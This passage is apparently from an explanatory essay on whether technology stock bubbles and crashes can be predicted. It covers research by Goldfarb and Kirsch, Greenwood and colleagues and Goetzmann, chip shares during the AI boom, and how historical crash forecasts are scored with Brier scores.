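Few ordinary people could have invested in National Bell. Twelve investors owned 56 percent of the company, and the other shareholders' holdings averaged more than $1,100 at face value, about three years' earnings for an American worker.

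Trading became easier in 1881. Goldfarb and Kirsch used Boston newspapers to reconstruct the share price of American Bell, the successor company. It rose from $145 that October to $296 in March 1883, then fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, perhaps because lawsuits over Bell's patents were still going on. That was a fall of 49 percent, just short of the 50 percent that some researchers use to define a crash. After Bell won in the Supreme Court, the price settled at $200 to $230.

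RCA is much easier to classify, because its share price rose thirteenfold before the crash of 1929 and then fell 97 percent. Radio had all four factors by then, but so did the 1920s stock market as a whole, with its many new investors. Since the whole market crashed in 1929, we can't tell from RCA's fall how much of the damage was due to radio.

### Why another count finds bubbles in most cases

Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues (2018), in *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, also studied a large set of innovations, and found bubbles in 73 percent of them. That is surprisingly high, given how many technologies on Goldfarb and Kirsch's list had none. The studies differ in several ways:

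| | Goldfarb and Kirsch | Sorescu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Innovations | 58 from 1850–1970, then 30 later ones | 51 from 1825–2000 |
| Prices | Share indexes, some rebuilt from old records | Shares of the innovations' parent companies |
| Definition of a bubble | A boom and bust with an influx of novices and an identifiable story | A rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline |
| Method | Historical research and a measure of price swings | Statistical tests of share prices |

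The findings probably differ mainly because the studies define bubbles differently. A boom and bust among experienced investors counts as a bubble for Sorescu and colleagues but not for Goldfarb and Kirsch. The samples matter too. A study that tests the share prices of parent companies has to leave out technologies that the public had no way to invest in. Goldfarb and Kirsch include such technologies because they want to know when bubbles don't form.

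Some of the 73 percent may not have been overpriced. Sorescu and colleagues found that the parent companies' shares beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end. Suppose a share rises from $100 to $300 and falls back to $150, while the market gains 20 percent. The share has beaten the market over the whole period, even though someone who bought at the peak has lost half their money. Its rise and fall meet the study's definition of a bubble, but at least part of the rise was justified.

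In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), Alina Sorescu criticised earlier researchers for relying on "hindsight analysis of stock price fluctuations" instead of formal tests. Formal tests make the count of bubbles easier to repeat, but researchers still have to choose which innovations to include. *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2014), a preliminary version of the study, covered only 16 innovations, compared with 51 in the later version. Even if those 51 were a random sample, the true share of innovations that had bubbles could be from about 59 to 83 percent.

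The two studies agree better on which technologies attract bubbles. Sorescu and colleagues found larger bubbles for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public when they went on sale, or more likely to have indirect network effects, which make a product more useful as other companies make things for it, as with smartphones and apps. The first two findings match Goldfarb and Kirsch's factors, because radical products bring more uncertainty and visible ones are easier to tell stories about. Pástor and Veronesi also expect the largest booms and busts where uncertainty is high and adoption is fast, although their model assumes rational investors. The evidence for the role of uncertainty is therefore strong whichever explanation of bubbles is right, but the case that novice investors matter depends much more on Goldfarb and Kirsch's own evidence.

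Sorescu and colleagues also report that companies usually sell new shares during these bubbles, and sell more when the bubble is larger. This supports Perez and Janeway's claim that speculation pays for building, though it doesn't show whether the companies spent the money well.

### Problems with the score

Goldfarb and Kirsch include novices and a story in their definition of a bubble, so that part of their argument is circular. It can be tested only if the outcome is a boom and bust identified from prices alone, because novices and stories could then turn out to make no difference.

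Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that rising prices attract novices. Rising prices also give journalists a story and make it easier for pure plays to sell shares, as many of the 127 aviation companies may have found. So three of the four factors tend to increase once a boom is under way. A high score could then mean that a boom has already started, which is useful but much less useful than a warning beforehand.

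The researchers also knew how each case ended. Someone who rates the uncertainty around radio in 1925 already knows that the stock market crashed in 1929, and may remember the wilder newspaper stories better than the sober ones. Reading newspapers from the time reduces this problem but can't remove it. Goldfarb and Kirsch fixed their framework before applying it to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, personal computers, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. They therefore couldn't adjust the factors to fit the new cases, but they still knew that internet shares had crashed.

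The 58 cases are spread over nine possible scores, an average of about six per score, and they aren't independent. Radio and aviation boomed in the same market, drew on the same new investors and crashed in the same year. The Depression then drove novices away from shares, which may be why some inventions of the 1930s had no bubble.

A subtler problem is that the list includes only major innovations. Goldfarb and Kirsch chose technologies for their importance, not for having had bubbles, but people could often judge that importance only decades later. Investors during a boom don't know whether their technology belongs on such a list. We can therefore learn little from the sample about technologies that attract a lot of money and then fail.

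Goldfarb and Kirsch discuss technologies that, by their theory, should have had bubbles but did not, and they claim only that the factors raise the probability of one. Television shared many of the factors that made radio prone to a bubble, but it did not have one. Kirsch thinks investors had learned from radio how broadcasters make money, and he says the industry "sort of bailed out those early investors" by succeeding.

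### Eight out of eight for AI

For a 2025 *Wired* article, the journalist Brian Merchant asked Goldfarb to apply the framework to AI. Goldfarb found all four factors and gave AI the maximum score of 8. Merchant named aviation and broadcast radio as two of AI's closest precedents.

Goldfarb was already worried about AI in February 2019, when the book came out. Asked in Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* whether any bubbles were forming, he answered, "Certainly in machine learning." That was almost four years before ChatGPT, so anyone who sold because of it would have missed most of the AI boom. He also thought that Tesla, Uber and perhaps Lyft were overvalued. Lyft went public that March at $72 a share and traded below $10 in 2023, but Uber's shares rose well above their offer price. Tesla's shares rose about twentyfold by November 2021, and even after their crash they cost about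 five times as much as when he spoke.

The score for AI also shows a practical limit of the scale, which can't register a further increase in risk once a technology has the top score. In 2019 people who wanted to invest in AI mostly had to buy large companies with many other businesses. By 2025 they had more choice, but the leading AI laboratories were still private. *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that Anthropic went public only in November 2026, at a value of about $1.5 trillion, and that SpaceX had presented itself as an AI company before its own share sale that summer. By Goldfarb and Kirsch's reasoning, new pure plays of this size should make a bubble more likely, but AI already had the top score.

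A score of 8 means AI resembles the technologies that had bubbles more than those that did not. To turn that into a probability, a forecaster needs to know how often technologies with the same score crashed, and any estimate will be rough because there are so few such technologies. If five technologies had scored 8 and all five had crashed, the true crash rate could still be as low as 55 percent, since that rate would produce five crashes out of five about one time in 20.

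The score doesn't estimate when a bubble will burst, how far prices will fall or which companies will survive. Goldfarb told Maryland Today that bubbles burst when some of the uncertainty is resolved and investors can no longer believe the story. His example is the Christmas season of 1999, when it became clear that some online shops couldn't deliver goods profitably. But eToys shares had sunk before the company published its Christmas results, and the Nasdaq kept rising afterwards.

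## Does a steep rise in share prices predict a crash?

Base rates, or how often an outcome followed in comparable past cases, are easier to estimate from share prices than from Goldfarb and Kirsch's list of innovations, because every industry with listed companies has a price history. Crashes are much more common than usual after a steep rise, but investors who keep their shares do about as well on average as the rest of the market.

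### Forty American run-ups

To test Fama's argument, Greenwood and colleagues searched the records of 48 American industries from 1926 to 2014 for run-ups. An industry qualified in the first month in which it met three conditions:

- It had returned at least 100 percent over two years, counting dividends.
- It had beaten the whole market by at least 100 percentage points over the same two years.
- It had returned at least 50 percent over five years, which rules out most industries that were only recovering from a slump.

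They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40 percent from any high point within the next two years. Of the 40 run-ups they found, 21 ended in a crash, or 53 percent. The base rate for American industries in any two-year period was 14 percent. They then repeated the count for larger and smaller run-ups, and for industries in other countries:

| Minimum run-up over two years | US run-ups | Share that crashed | Run-ups abroad | Share that crashed |
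|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 237 | 36% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 153 | 42% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 107 | 50% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 74 | 53% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 51 | 67% |
| Any two-year period | | 14% | | 24% |

The rows overlap, because an industry that gained 150 percent had already passed the lower thresholds. After an industry's share prices double, a crash is almost four times as likely as usual in the United States but only twice as likely abroad, where crashes are more common to begin with. The American figure of 80 percent comes from just 15 run-ups, of which 12 crashed.

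### How both sides can be right

Fama's claim concerns average returns, and on these he is mostly right. The American industries returned nothing on average over the two years after the alarm (the month in which they first qualified), and neither beat nor lagged the market. The average hides two very different groups:

| | Run-ups | Average return after one year | Average return after two years |
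|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 21 | −5% | −42% |
| Did not crash | 19 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 40 | 7% | 0% |

The second group's gains almost exactly offset the first group's losses, so a fund manager who only has to match the market over many such bets has no reason to sell. But a heavy loss has become almost four times as likely, which should matter to someone about to retire or a regulator worried about banks.

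Whether the average return is "unusually low" also depends on the comparison. The whole market tended to do badly after these run-ups, so an industry could match the market and still do badly. The 40 industries lost 10 percent relative to safe assets over two years, while American industries normally gained 21 percent. With so few cases, the 10 percent loss could be due to chance. After run-ups of at least 150 percent, the loss was 28 percent. Fama's position is therefore strongest for moderate run-ups and for investors who compare their returns with the market's.

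### The cost of selling early

In the 21 cases that ended in a crash, prices peaked on average six months after the alarm, about 30 percent above their level when it was raised. If someone sells when an industry's share index is at 100, and the index rises to 130 and then falls 40 percent to 78, the seller still avoids a 22 percent loss. If the index had instead risen 67 percent before the same fall, it would have ended at 100, and the seller would have gained only the interest on the cash.

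In general, a seller breaks even when

further rise = fall / (1 − fall)

with both written as fractions, so 0.4 / 0.6 gives 67 percent. The deeper the crash, the earlier a seller can afford to be:

| Further rise after selling at 100 | Index after a 40% fall | Index after a 60% fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 |
| 30% | 78 | 52 |
| 67% | 100 | 67 |
| 100% | 120 | 80 |
| 150% | 150 | 100 |

Share prices fell by an average of 60 percent in the American crashes, so most early sellers came out ahead. In 20 of the 21 cases, an investor who held for two years after the alarm lost money. The exception was precious-metals companies, whose alarm came in December 1979. Their shares more than doubled, then fell 48 percent, and holders were still up 9 percent two years after the alarm.

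Nobody knows at the time of an alarm whether a crash will follow. An investor who sold at all 40 alarms would have avoided a loss over the next two years in 23 cases and missed a gain in 17. In the 12 cases where the crash began more than three months after the alarm, that investor would have missed an average gain of 22 percent in the first year.

Short selling is riskier than selling shares you own. Computer hardware stocks set off the alarm in March 1999, rose another 113 percent over 17 months, and then lost 68 percent. A short seller who bet $100 against them in March 1999 would have been down $113 at the peak. Greenwood and colleagues warn that anyone making such bets needs "extremely deep pockets".

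Individual shares can also take a long time to fall. Klement's *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* summarises research by Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood on American shares since 1980 that doubled within six months and later lost at least half their value. About a quarter of them took more than a year after their peak to fall that far. The sample includes only shares that crashed, so it can't show how likely a crash is.

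### What the run-ups that crashed had in common

Greenwood and colleagues compared the two groups at the time of the alarm, using information that investors could have had:

| American industries at the alarm | Crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Return in the first year of the run-up | 49% | 51% |
| Percentage points added in the second year | 123 | 91 |
| Companies that had recently gone public or issued many new shares | 34% | 22% |
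| Change in volatility ranking over the past year | Up 9 places in 100 | Down 3 places in 100 |
| Price-earnings ratio of the whole market, using ten years' average earnings | 25 | 19 |

Industries that later crashed and those that did not had nearly identical first years. Prices then accelerated more in the industries that crashed, which fits the idea that investors extrapolate from recent gains. Companies in those industries also sold more new shares, as one would expect if managers thought their shares were expensive, though companies with good projects raise money too.

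Trading volume, a well-known symptom of bubbles, did not distinguish the industries that crashed from those that didn't. Both groups had high volume and high sales growth. In the American data, the industries that crashed had older companies on average, but the younger companies within them had gained the most. Abroad, the industries that crashed had younger companies.

Testing many features can produce false discoveries. If 11 useless and unrelated features each have a 5 percent chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 43 percent. Greenwood and colleagues corrected for this in two ways. In the American data, only acceleration clearly remains significant after the stricter correction. Six features remain significant after the looser one, which tolerates a small share of false discoveries.

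The results are weaker once the market's movement is removed. Only rising volatility and large gains among younger companies then predicted American industries' later returns, and neither passed even the looser correction. An investor who sold a booming industry and bought the rest of the market would often have lost money anyway, because the market fell 13 percent on average in the two years after the alarms that preceded crashes. Much of the danger these features detect is probably market-wide rather than specific to the industry.

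### Whole markets that doubled

In *Bubble Investing*, Goetzmann (2015) reached a much less alarming conclusion. He counted how often national stock markets that had doubled went on to lose half their value, and he included some markets that wars and revolutions had closed.

| Starting point | Cases | Halved after one year | Halved after five years | Doubled again after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
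| Doubled in one year | 72 | 4.2% | 15.3% | 26.4% |
| Doubled in three years | 460 | 4.6% | 10.4% | 21.7% |
| Any year | About 3,300 | 2.2% | 6.3% | 25.7% |

Of the 72 markets that doubled in a year, only three lost the whole gain in the next year: Argentina in 1977, Austria in 1924 and Poland in 1994. The counts are so small that choices about the data affect the result. A month earlier, Goetzmann had counted 58 doublings and found that four of those markets, or 6.9 percent, halved in the next year.

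The gap between 4 percent and 53 percent comes largely from how each study defines a crash. Goetzmann compares the later price with the price at the end of the boom, while Greenwood and colleagues measure the fall from the highest point reached afterwards. If prices rise another 30 percent after the boom, they must then fall 62 percent to count as a halving by Goetzmann's definition. Only eight of the 40 American industries had lost at least half their value two years after the alarm, so a test like Goetzmann's would lower their crash rate from 53 percent to 20 percent.

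Whole markets are also steadier than single industries, because gains in some companies offset losses in others. The industry figures are more relevant to someone who owns shares in a company that works only on a booming technology, while Goetzmann's are more relevant to someone whose fund holds the whole market.

### More crashes, or more of everything?

Goetzmann and colleagues later extended the industry study to 2024, which brought the number of run-ups to 48. They also applied it to American industries from 1871 to 1938 and found 52 more. In both sets, prices were flat on average after a run-up. The older set is a valuable check because Greenwood and colleagues had chosen their thresholds without using most of it.

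However, they interpret the crashes differently. They found that industries whose share prices had doubled within 12 months were much more likely than usual to crash in the next year, but also much more likely to boom again. They think a search for steep rises mainly picks out volatile industries, which have more extreme outcomes of both kinds.

Greenwood and colleagues had considered this explanation and found that, among industries with similar volatility, those with a run-up still crashed more often. They also found that large further gains did not become more common as run-ups got bigger. After a run-up of 50 percent, industries went on to beat safe assets by at least 40 percent in 20 percent of cases, compared with 18 percent after a doubling.

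That comparison is slightly biased towards crashes, because a crash counts if it happens at any time in the two years, while a boom counts only if the gain is still there at the end. Computer hardware stocks more than doubled after their alarm in 1999, but the table lists them as a crash and not as a boom. The evidence that run-ups raise the risk of a crash is solid, but the claim that they don't raise the chance of another boom is less secure.

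The record of the whole American market since 1792 can't show whether a steep rise in prices predicts a crash. Goetzmann and colleagues found 65 months in which prices had at least doubled over three years. Within five years, prices lost the entire gain after ten of these months and doubled again after seven. But the three-year periods ending in neighbouring months mostly overlap, so these counts may reflect only one or two events.

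### Few cases and chosen thresholds

The industry figures have the same problem. The 21 American crashes cluster in about eight periods. Four of the alarms came in 1928–29 (cars, chemicals, electrical equipment and utilities) and five in 1999–2000. If the 40 run-ups were independent, the true crash rate could plausibly lie between 37 and 68 percent, but they are not, so the range is wider.

The thresholds are reasonable but somewhat arbitrary, as Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge. A two-year limit stops a forecaster from predicting a crash in 1996 and claiming success in 2000. It also excludes slow declines. An industry that loses 20 percent a year for four years falls 59 percent in total but only 36 percent in the first two years, so its decline doesn't count as a crash.

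### Chip shares from 2024 to 2026

During the AI boom, people have used the study to make forecasts. In June 2024 the columnist Mark Hulbert noted that chip shares had beaten the market by almost 200 percentage points in two years. In *Nvidia's rebound from its correction only makes the stock more dangerous*, he called a 40 percent fall within two years "nearly certain". Greenwood and colleagues use the same phrase about the largest run-ups, but it overstates their evidence, since only 12 of those 15 run-ups were followed by a crash.

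Hulbert listed five earlier forecasts he had based on the study, and four had come true. Three of those were about bitcoin and one was about Tesla, and both are so volatile that large falls are common anyway. The only forecast about an industry, technology hardware in 2021, was wrong.

Whether the 2024 forecast came true depends on how one scores it. The PHLX Semiconductor index, the usual measure of American chip shares, fell by roughly 40 percent between July 2024 and April 2025, right at the study's threshold. But it was never 40 percent below its level on the day of the column, the comparison Hulbert had used for his failed forecast. By the end of 2025 it was well above its level on the day of the column.

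Bloomberg (2025) reported on 15 December that the chip industry had triggered the test again by meeting all three conditions, according to strategists at Ned Davis Research. Rivas (2025), in *Chip Stocks Are In a Bubble. Here's More Good News*, quotes their caution that the test "does nothing to tell you about when an industry will peak". The technology sector as a whole didn't qualify because its lead over the market had never exceeded 69 points in that boom. The strategists also applied the test to single companies. Sherwood News' *Chip stocks are in a bubble, at least by this definition* reports that 29 members of the S&P 500 met it, compared with 46 in 2000. The study's crash rates describe whole industries, so they don't apply to those 29 companies.

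Someone who sold chip shares two weeks after the warning would have sold with the index at 7,083, its 2025 close (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*, 2026). The index set a record on 22 June 2026 and was 23 percent lower by the end of July (Fortune, 2026). On 6 October it closed at 13,218 (EconoTimes, *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close*, 2026), 87 percent above its level at the sale. On 4 December, a day after passing 10,000, it fell 6.4 percent (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*, 2026), to about 9,400.

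By then the index had fallen close to 40 percent from its June record. Axios' *Chip stocks plunge despite strong report from Samsung* (2026) reported that a similar chip fund was up more than 80 percent for the year in early July, after falling 15 percent since the end of June. If the index had moved in the same way, it stood near 15,000 at the end of June and had lost about 37 percent by 4 December. Even a 40 percent fall, to 9,000, would leave it 27 percent above the early seller's price. The seller would break even, before interest and dividends, only if the index fell another quarter from 9,400.

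## Has anyone reliably called the turn?

Selling after a steep rise can mean missing months or years of further gains, so many investors look for a forecaster who can say when the rise will end. After every crash, some people seem to have predicted its timing. To judge whether they had any skill, we need forecasts that could have been wrong, including the ones nobody remembers.

### How to score a crash forecast

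To be checkable, a crash forecast must include an index, a threshold, a date and a probability. For example, a forecaster could give a 30 percent chance that the Nasdaq composite will close at least 40 percent below its record high before the end of next year.

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the crash happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for the worst possible.

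Suppose five people each make a forecast every year for five years, and the crash comes in the fifth:

| Forecast | Penalty in each of years 1–4 | Penalty in year 5 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every year | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 50% every year | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% every year | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 20% every year | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 10% for four years, then 60% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

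The person who said 90 percent every year will be famous for predicting the crash, but did much worse than the person who always ruled a crash out. The person who said 20 percent knew how often crashes happen but nothing about when this one would come. Only the last forecaster showed any skill at timing, but one crash is too little evidence to rule out luck.

The forecast "It will end badly" can't be scored, because it has no date and no threshold for how large a fall would count. A year without a crash doesn't count against it, and almost any fall can count in its favour. A pessimist who never gives a date will nearly always be right eventually. If the chance of a crash is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 88 percent.

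### Famous warnings from 1929 to 2000

Roger Babson, who ran a business forecasting service, said in early September 1929 that "a crash is coming, and it may be terrific". The Dow had peaked at 381 days before, and by 13 November it had fallen 48 percent to 199. But Babson had predicted crashes in 1926, 1927 and 1928 too. If we treat each warning as a 90 percent forecast of a crash by the end of the same year, his Brier score for the four years is 0.61. Someone who sold at the end of 1926, with the Dow at 157, would have missed a boom that more than doubled prices. Even at its November 1929 low, the Dow was about a quarter above that level. Babson also expected a recovery in 1930, but the Dow fell by a third that year.

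Irving Fisher, the leading American economist of the time, made the opposite mistake in October 1929, when he said that share prices had reached a permanently high plateau. *Lessons for 2017 from a Man Who 'Called' the Crash of 1929* (Zweig, 2017) reports that Fisher, in a 1930 book, credited the Karsten Statistical Laboratory with showing that shares were up to 25 percent overvalued by early 1929. The estimate did not include a date for a fall in prices, and the Dow gained 27 percent between the end of 1928 and its peak.

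On 5 December 1996, Greenspan asked how we know when "irrational exuberance" has pushed prices too high (Federal Reserve Board, 1996). He mentioned Japan's long decline but gave no index, threshold, date or probability, so the remark wasn't a forecast. The Dow dropped 145 points in the first half-hour of trading the next day, then gained about 1,000 points over the following six months, according to a May 2000 client memo by Howard Marks, an investment manager at Oaktree Capital.

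Whether Greenspan was right depends on which index and date one uses. *Irrational Exuberance, Reconsidered* (Siegel, 2006) gives the Dow's level on the day of the speech, and *Party Like It's ... 1996* (Calculated Risk, 2009) gives the S&P 500's. The Vindicator's *DOW LANDMARKS Historic moments* gives the Dow's levels in 2000 and 2002.

| Index | Day of the speech | Peak in 2000 | Low in 2002 | Low in 2009 |
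|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow | 6,437 | 11,723 | 7,286 | 6,547 |
| S&P 500 | 744 | 1,527 | 777 | 677 |
| Nasdaq | About 1,300 | 5,048 | 1,114 | 1,269 |

Even at its lows in 2002 and 2009, the Dow was above its level on the day of the speech. The S&P 500 was also above its level that day at its 2002 low, but fell below it in 2009. Someone who sold the Nasdaq on the day of the speech could have bought it back 14 percent cheaper, but only by waiting almost six years and then correctly guessing the bottom. Adjusted for inflation, the Nasdaq was back at its level on the day of the speech by September 2001, according to the calculation in R Street Institute's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now*.

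Shiller's *Irrational Exuberance* had the best timing of any famous warning, appearing in March 2000, the month the Nasdaq peaked. Shiller expected poor returns over the next ten or twenty years but did not predict when prices would turn. Ten years later the S&P 500 was 22 percent lower, excluding dividends. But the same approach had been badly wrong from a starting date three years earlier. In work published in 1998, Shiller and the economist John Campbell used similar measures of value to project a large fall in real share prices over the following decade. Prices instead rose by nearly half after inflation between January 1997 and January 2007.

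Marks also did well. At the end of 1999 he wrote a memo on internet shares that mentioned 14 companies, and by 14 April 2000 their shares had fallen 50 percent on average. He admitted, though, that he had been complaining about the market "for far too long".

Some warnings will be well timed by luck alone. If 1,000 commentators each pick a month at random in the same decade to announce that a boom is over, about eight will pick the month of the peak. We would need to know how many people gave warnings, and how often, before crediting a well-timed one to skill.

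### Two hedge funds

Professional investors are a better test than commentators because they lose money when they are wrong. Two of the best-known hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy investors and institutions) responded to the internet boom in opposite ways.

Julian Robertson's Tiger Management avoided technology shares. On 30 March 2000, 20 days after the Nasdaq peaked, Robertson told investors in a letter that he was closing his funds (Tiger Management, 2000). He described the boom as a "Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse", but wrote that he had "no advantage" in predicting when the market would change.

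Tiger's assets had shrunk from $21 billion to $6 billion in 18 months. Withdrawals of $7.7 billion explain about half of the decline, and losses explain most of the rest. Fortune (2022) recounts that a losing bet on the yen in 1998 had already driven investors away, so technology wasn't the only cause. Robertson was right about the crash, but his investors left before he could profit from it.

In early 1999, George Soros's Quantum Fund, which Stanley Druckenmiller managed, bet on a crash, lost money and then bet that prices would rise. Between June and September that year, Soros's firm raised the share of its stock portfolio invested in the most expensive Nasdaq companies from less than 20 percent to about 60 percent. The fund gained 35 percent in 1999 (Karchmer, 2000, *A shakeup at Soros funds*).

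The Wall Street Journal's *How the Soros Funds Lost Game of Chicken Against Tech Stocks* (2000) describes weekly meetings, starting in late 1999, at which Soros's managers discussed how to prepare for a sell-off. In early March 2000 Druckenmiller said they should probably "lighten up", but when prices fell in the middle of the month, the fund still held most of its technology shares. In five days it went from a 2 percent gain for the year to an 11 percent loss, and by the end of April it was down 22 percent.

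Druckenmiller resigned. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, comparing the boom to a baseball game, which normally has nine innings. Someone who invested in Quantum at the start of 1999 was still up about 5 percent at the end of April 2000, but the Nasdaq gained 76 percent over the same period, even after its fall.

### Why it can pay to wait

Druckenmiller's decision to stay in the market wasn't necessarily foolish. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), Abreu and Brunnermeier show why traders who know a share is overpriced may be right to keep it.

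In their model, enthusiasts keep pushing the price up after it has passed fundamental value. Informed traders notice this one after another, but none knows how many others already have. No single trader is rich enough to end the bubble, so the price collapses only when enough of them have sold. Traders make the largest profit by selling just before the collapse. If they sell much earlier they miss gains, and if they wait too long they take the loss.

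Suppose that one informed trader notices each month for 40 months, and that the price will collapse when 20 have sold. Until then, the share gains 2 percent a month more than cash. A trader who has just noticed could be the first or the last of the 40. If the bubble is equally likely to have started in any month, the best plan is to wait about five and a half months and then sell:

| | On noticing | Five and a half months later |
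|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collapse in the next month | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Loss if it collapses | 40% | 40% |
| Average loss from waiting another month | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Extra gain if it doesn't collapse | 2.0% | 2.0% |

In general, a trader should sell when

chance of a collapse × share of the price lost > extra growth from staying

The bubble in this example lasts about 25 months, and the price falls 40 percent when it bursts. If information spread twice as fast, so that 20 traders had noticed after ten months, the fall would be about 20 percent. If information spread slowly enough, too few informed traders would ever sell, and the bubble would grow until the enthusiasts couldn't sustain it.

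In the model, even minor news can cause a crash if everybody sees it, because many traders can then sell at the same time. This could be why internet shares lost more than half their value in five weeks in 2000 without news about profits that justified such a large fall. However, Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the enthusiasts keep buying and that informed traders can't see one another sell. In real markets, prices and trading volumes reveal some of that selling, so traders may be able to coordinate sooner.

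### Skill or luck?

In the example, all of the informed traders follow the same plan, but only the half who noticed earliest get out in time. After a real crash, we would probably call that half experts, but noticing early may be either skill or luck.

Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly reports that large investors must file with American regulators. They followed 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, chosen from lists printed before 1998 so that the sample wouldn't favour those who later did well. They defined technology shares as the fifth of Nasdaq shares with the highest prices relative to sales.

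Hedge funds had 31 percent of their stock portfolios in this group when the Nasdaq peaked, compared with 21 percent for the overall market. The reports don't include short positions, which could have offset these holdings. But hedge funds' returns also rose and fell with technology shares, so most of them were betting on the boom. Even the few funds that specialised in short selling didn't begin to bet heavily against technology until after July 1999.

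The managers were better at choosing when to sell shares in individual companies. Their average stake in a technology company fell from 0.54 percent one quarter before its share price peaked to 0.40 percent at the end of the peak quarter, and they sold more afterwards. They had many chances to switch between companies, because technology shares peaked at different times. Of the 1,019 that peaked in 1999 or 2000, only 285 did so in the first quarter of 2000.

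Brunnermeier and Nagel then calculated the return on a portfolio that copied the funds' technology holdings each quarter. It beat similar shares by 4.5 percent in the following quarter, and luck would produce a result that strong a little less than one time in ten. They ran 12 such tests, across three parts of the market and four quarters, so chance alone should produce about one result this strong. They found two, both for technology shares, where their theory predicted outperformance. They acknowledge that with only 12 quarters of data, it is hard to tell skill from luck.

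*Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) finds a similar pattern among a much larger group. Professional investors bought more new technology shares than individuals did until March 2000, then sold heavily while individuals bought faster. But if the professionals' selling caused the fall, the timing of their sales doesn't show that they could forecast it.

A much older case is the South Sea bubble of 1720. The South Sea Company took over British government debt in exchange for its shares. The share price rose from about £130 in January to nearly £1,000 in the summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) uses the daily trading records of Hoare's Bank in London, which bought shares although its partners seem to have thought them overpriced. The bank made more than £28,000, at a time when £200 a year was a comfortable middle-class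 income.

Temin and Voth argue that the bank "did not profit simply by chance". It traded for a long time, its partners were investing their own money, and they could have stayed out or bet against the shares. But this is one bank, and historians can study it partly because it survived with its archives intact.

Other investors in the same shares did much worse. Isaac Newton sold most of his in April and May 1720 at three or four times what he had paid. He bought again in mid-June at about double his selling price and kept buying until just before the collapse, according to Financial History (2018). Braggion and colleagues, in *Credit Provision and Stock Trading*, found that investors who had borrowed against their shares tended to buy after prices rose and lost heavily. The bookseller Thomas Guy did not need to call the turn, because he stayed out after selling. He sold too early, at prices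 between about £300 and £600, but made enough to found a London hospital.

There is some evidence that professionals can profit from a bubble and sell individual shares in time. There is much weaker evidence that they can predict the month when a whole market will turn. The hedge funds as a group still had a larger share of their holdings in technology stocks at the peak than the market did.

### Forecasts that people have scored

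Surveys record the probabilities people gave before they knew the outcome. Since 1989 Shiller has asked professional and individual investors in the United States to estimate the chance, within the next six months, of a one-day crash as bad as those of October 1929 and October 1987. Shiller, Goetzmann and Dasol Kim reported that the average answer up to 2015 was about 19 percent. Two such episodes in about a century make the base rate roughly 1 percent for a six-month period, and there were none during the survey years. These investors greatly overestimated the risk of a sudden crash, but their answers don't show how well they would forecast a slower decline like that of 2000–02.

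Company finance chiefs are too sure of their stock market forecasts. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 of their forecasts for the American market. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the actual return, but only 36 percent of the ranges did. The research firm CXO Advisory graded about 6,500 forecasts of the market's direction by 68 published experts and judged 47 percent to be accurate.

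Forecasting tournaments are more encouraging. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a large one from 2011 to 2015 and found that some people consistently beat the rest. But most questions were about world politics and could be answered within a year, and the tournament didn't cover a technology crash. Skill at those questions may not carry over to a market where thousands of professionals are already trying to make the same forecast.

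Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, would be useful because their prices can be read as probabilities. But before 2020 they dealt mostly with elections and sport, and they have no long record on technology crashes. Option prices go back much further, but the crash probabilities they imply tend to be too high, because investors will pay more than the average payout for something that pays in a crash, just as homeowners do for fire insurance.

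Any crash forecaster should at least beat the base rate. We can work out what that means for the 40 American industry run-ups that Greenwood and colleagues studied, of which 21 ended in a crash:

| Forecast after every run-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 14%, the usual crash rate for an industry | 0.40 |
| 53%, the crash rate after a run-up | 0.25 |
| 95%, or "nearly certain" | 0.43 |

Accounting for the run-up improves the score a lot, but treating a crash as nearly certain scores slightly worse than ignoring the run-up. The 53 percent forecast would probably do a little worse on new cases, because it was derived from the same 40 cases used to score it. A forecaster who claims to time crashes would need to score well below 0.25 on similar cases, and nobody has published such a record.

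### What would happen if everyone believed a date

Even a perfect method of forecasting crashes would stop working once everybody trusted it. Suppose all investors believe that a share now worth $100 will drop to $50 a year from today. Nobody will want to own it the day before the drop, so the price will fall a day early. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, as it does to a rational bubble with a known end date, so the price will fall immediately instead of on the forecast date. If investors require a return of 10 percent a year, they will pay only about $45 today for a share they expect to sell for $50.

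In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, too, the bubble lasts only because informed traders don't know when the others noticed it. If they all noticed it at the same time, each would try to sell just before the rest, and the price would collapse immediately.

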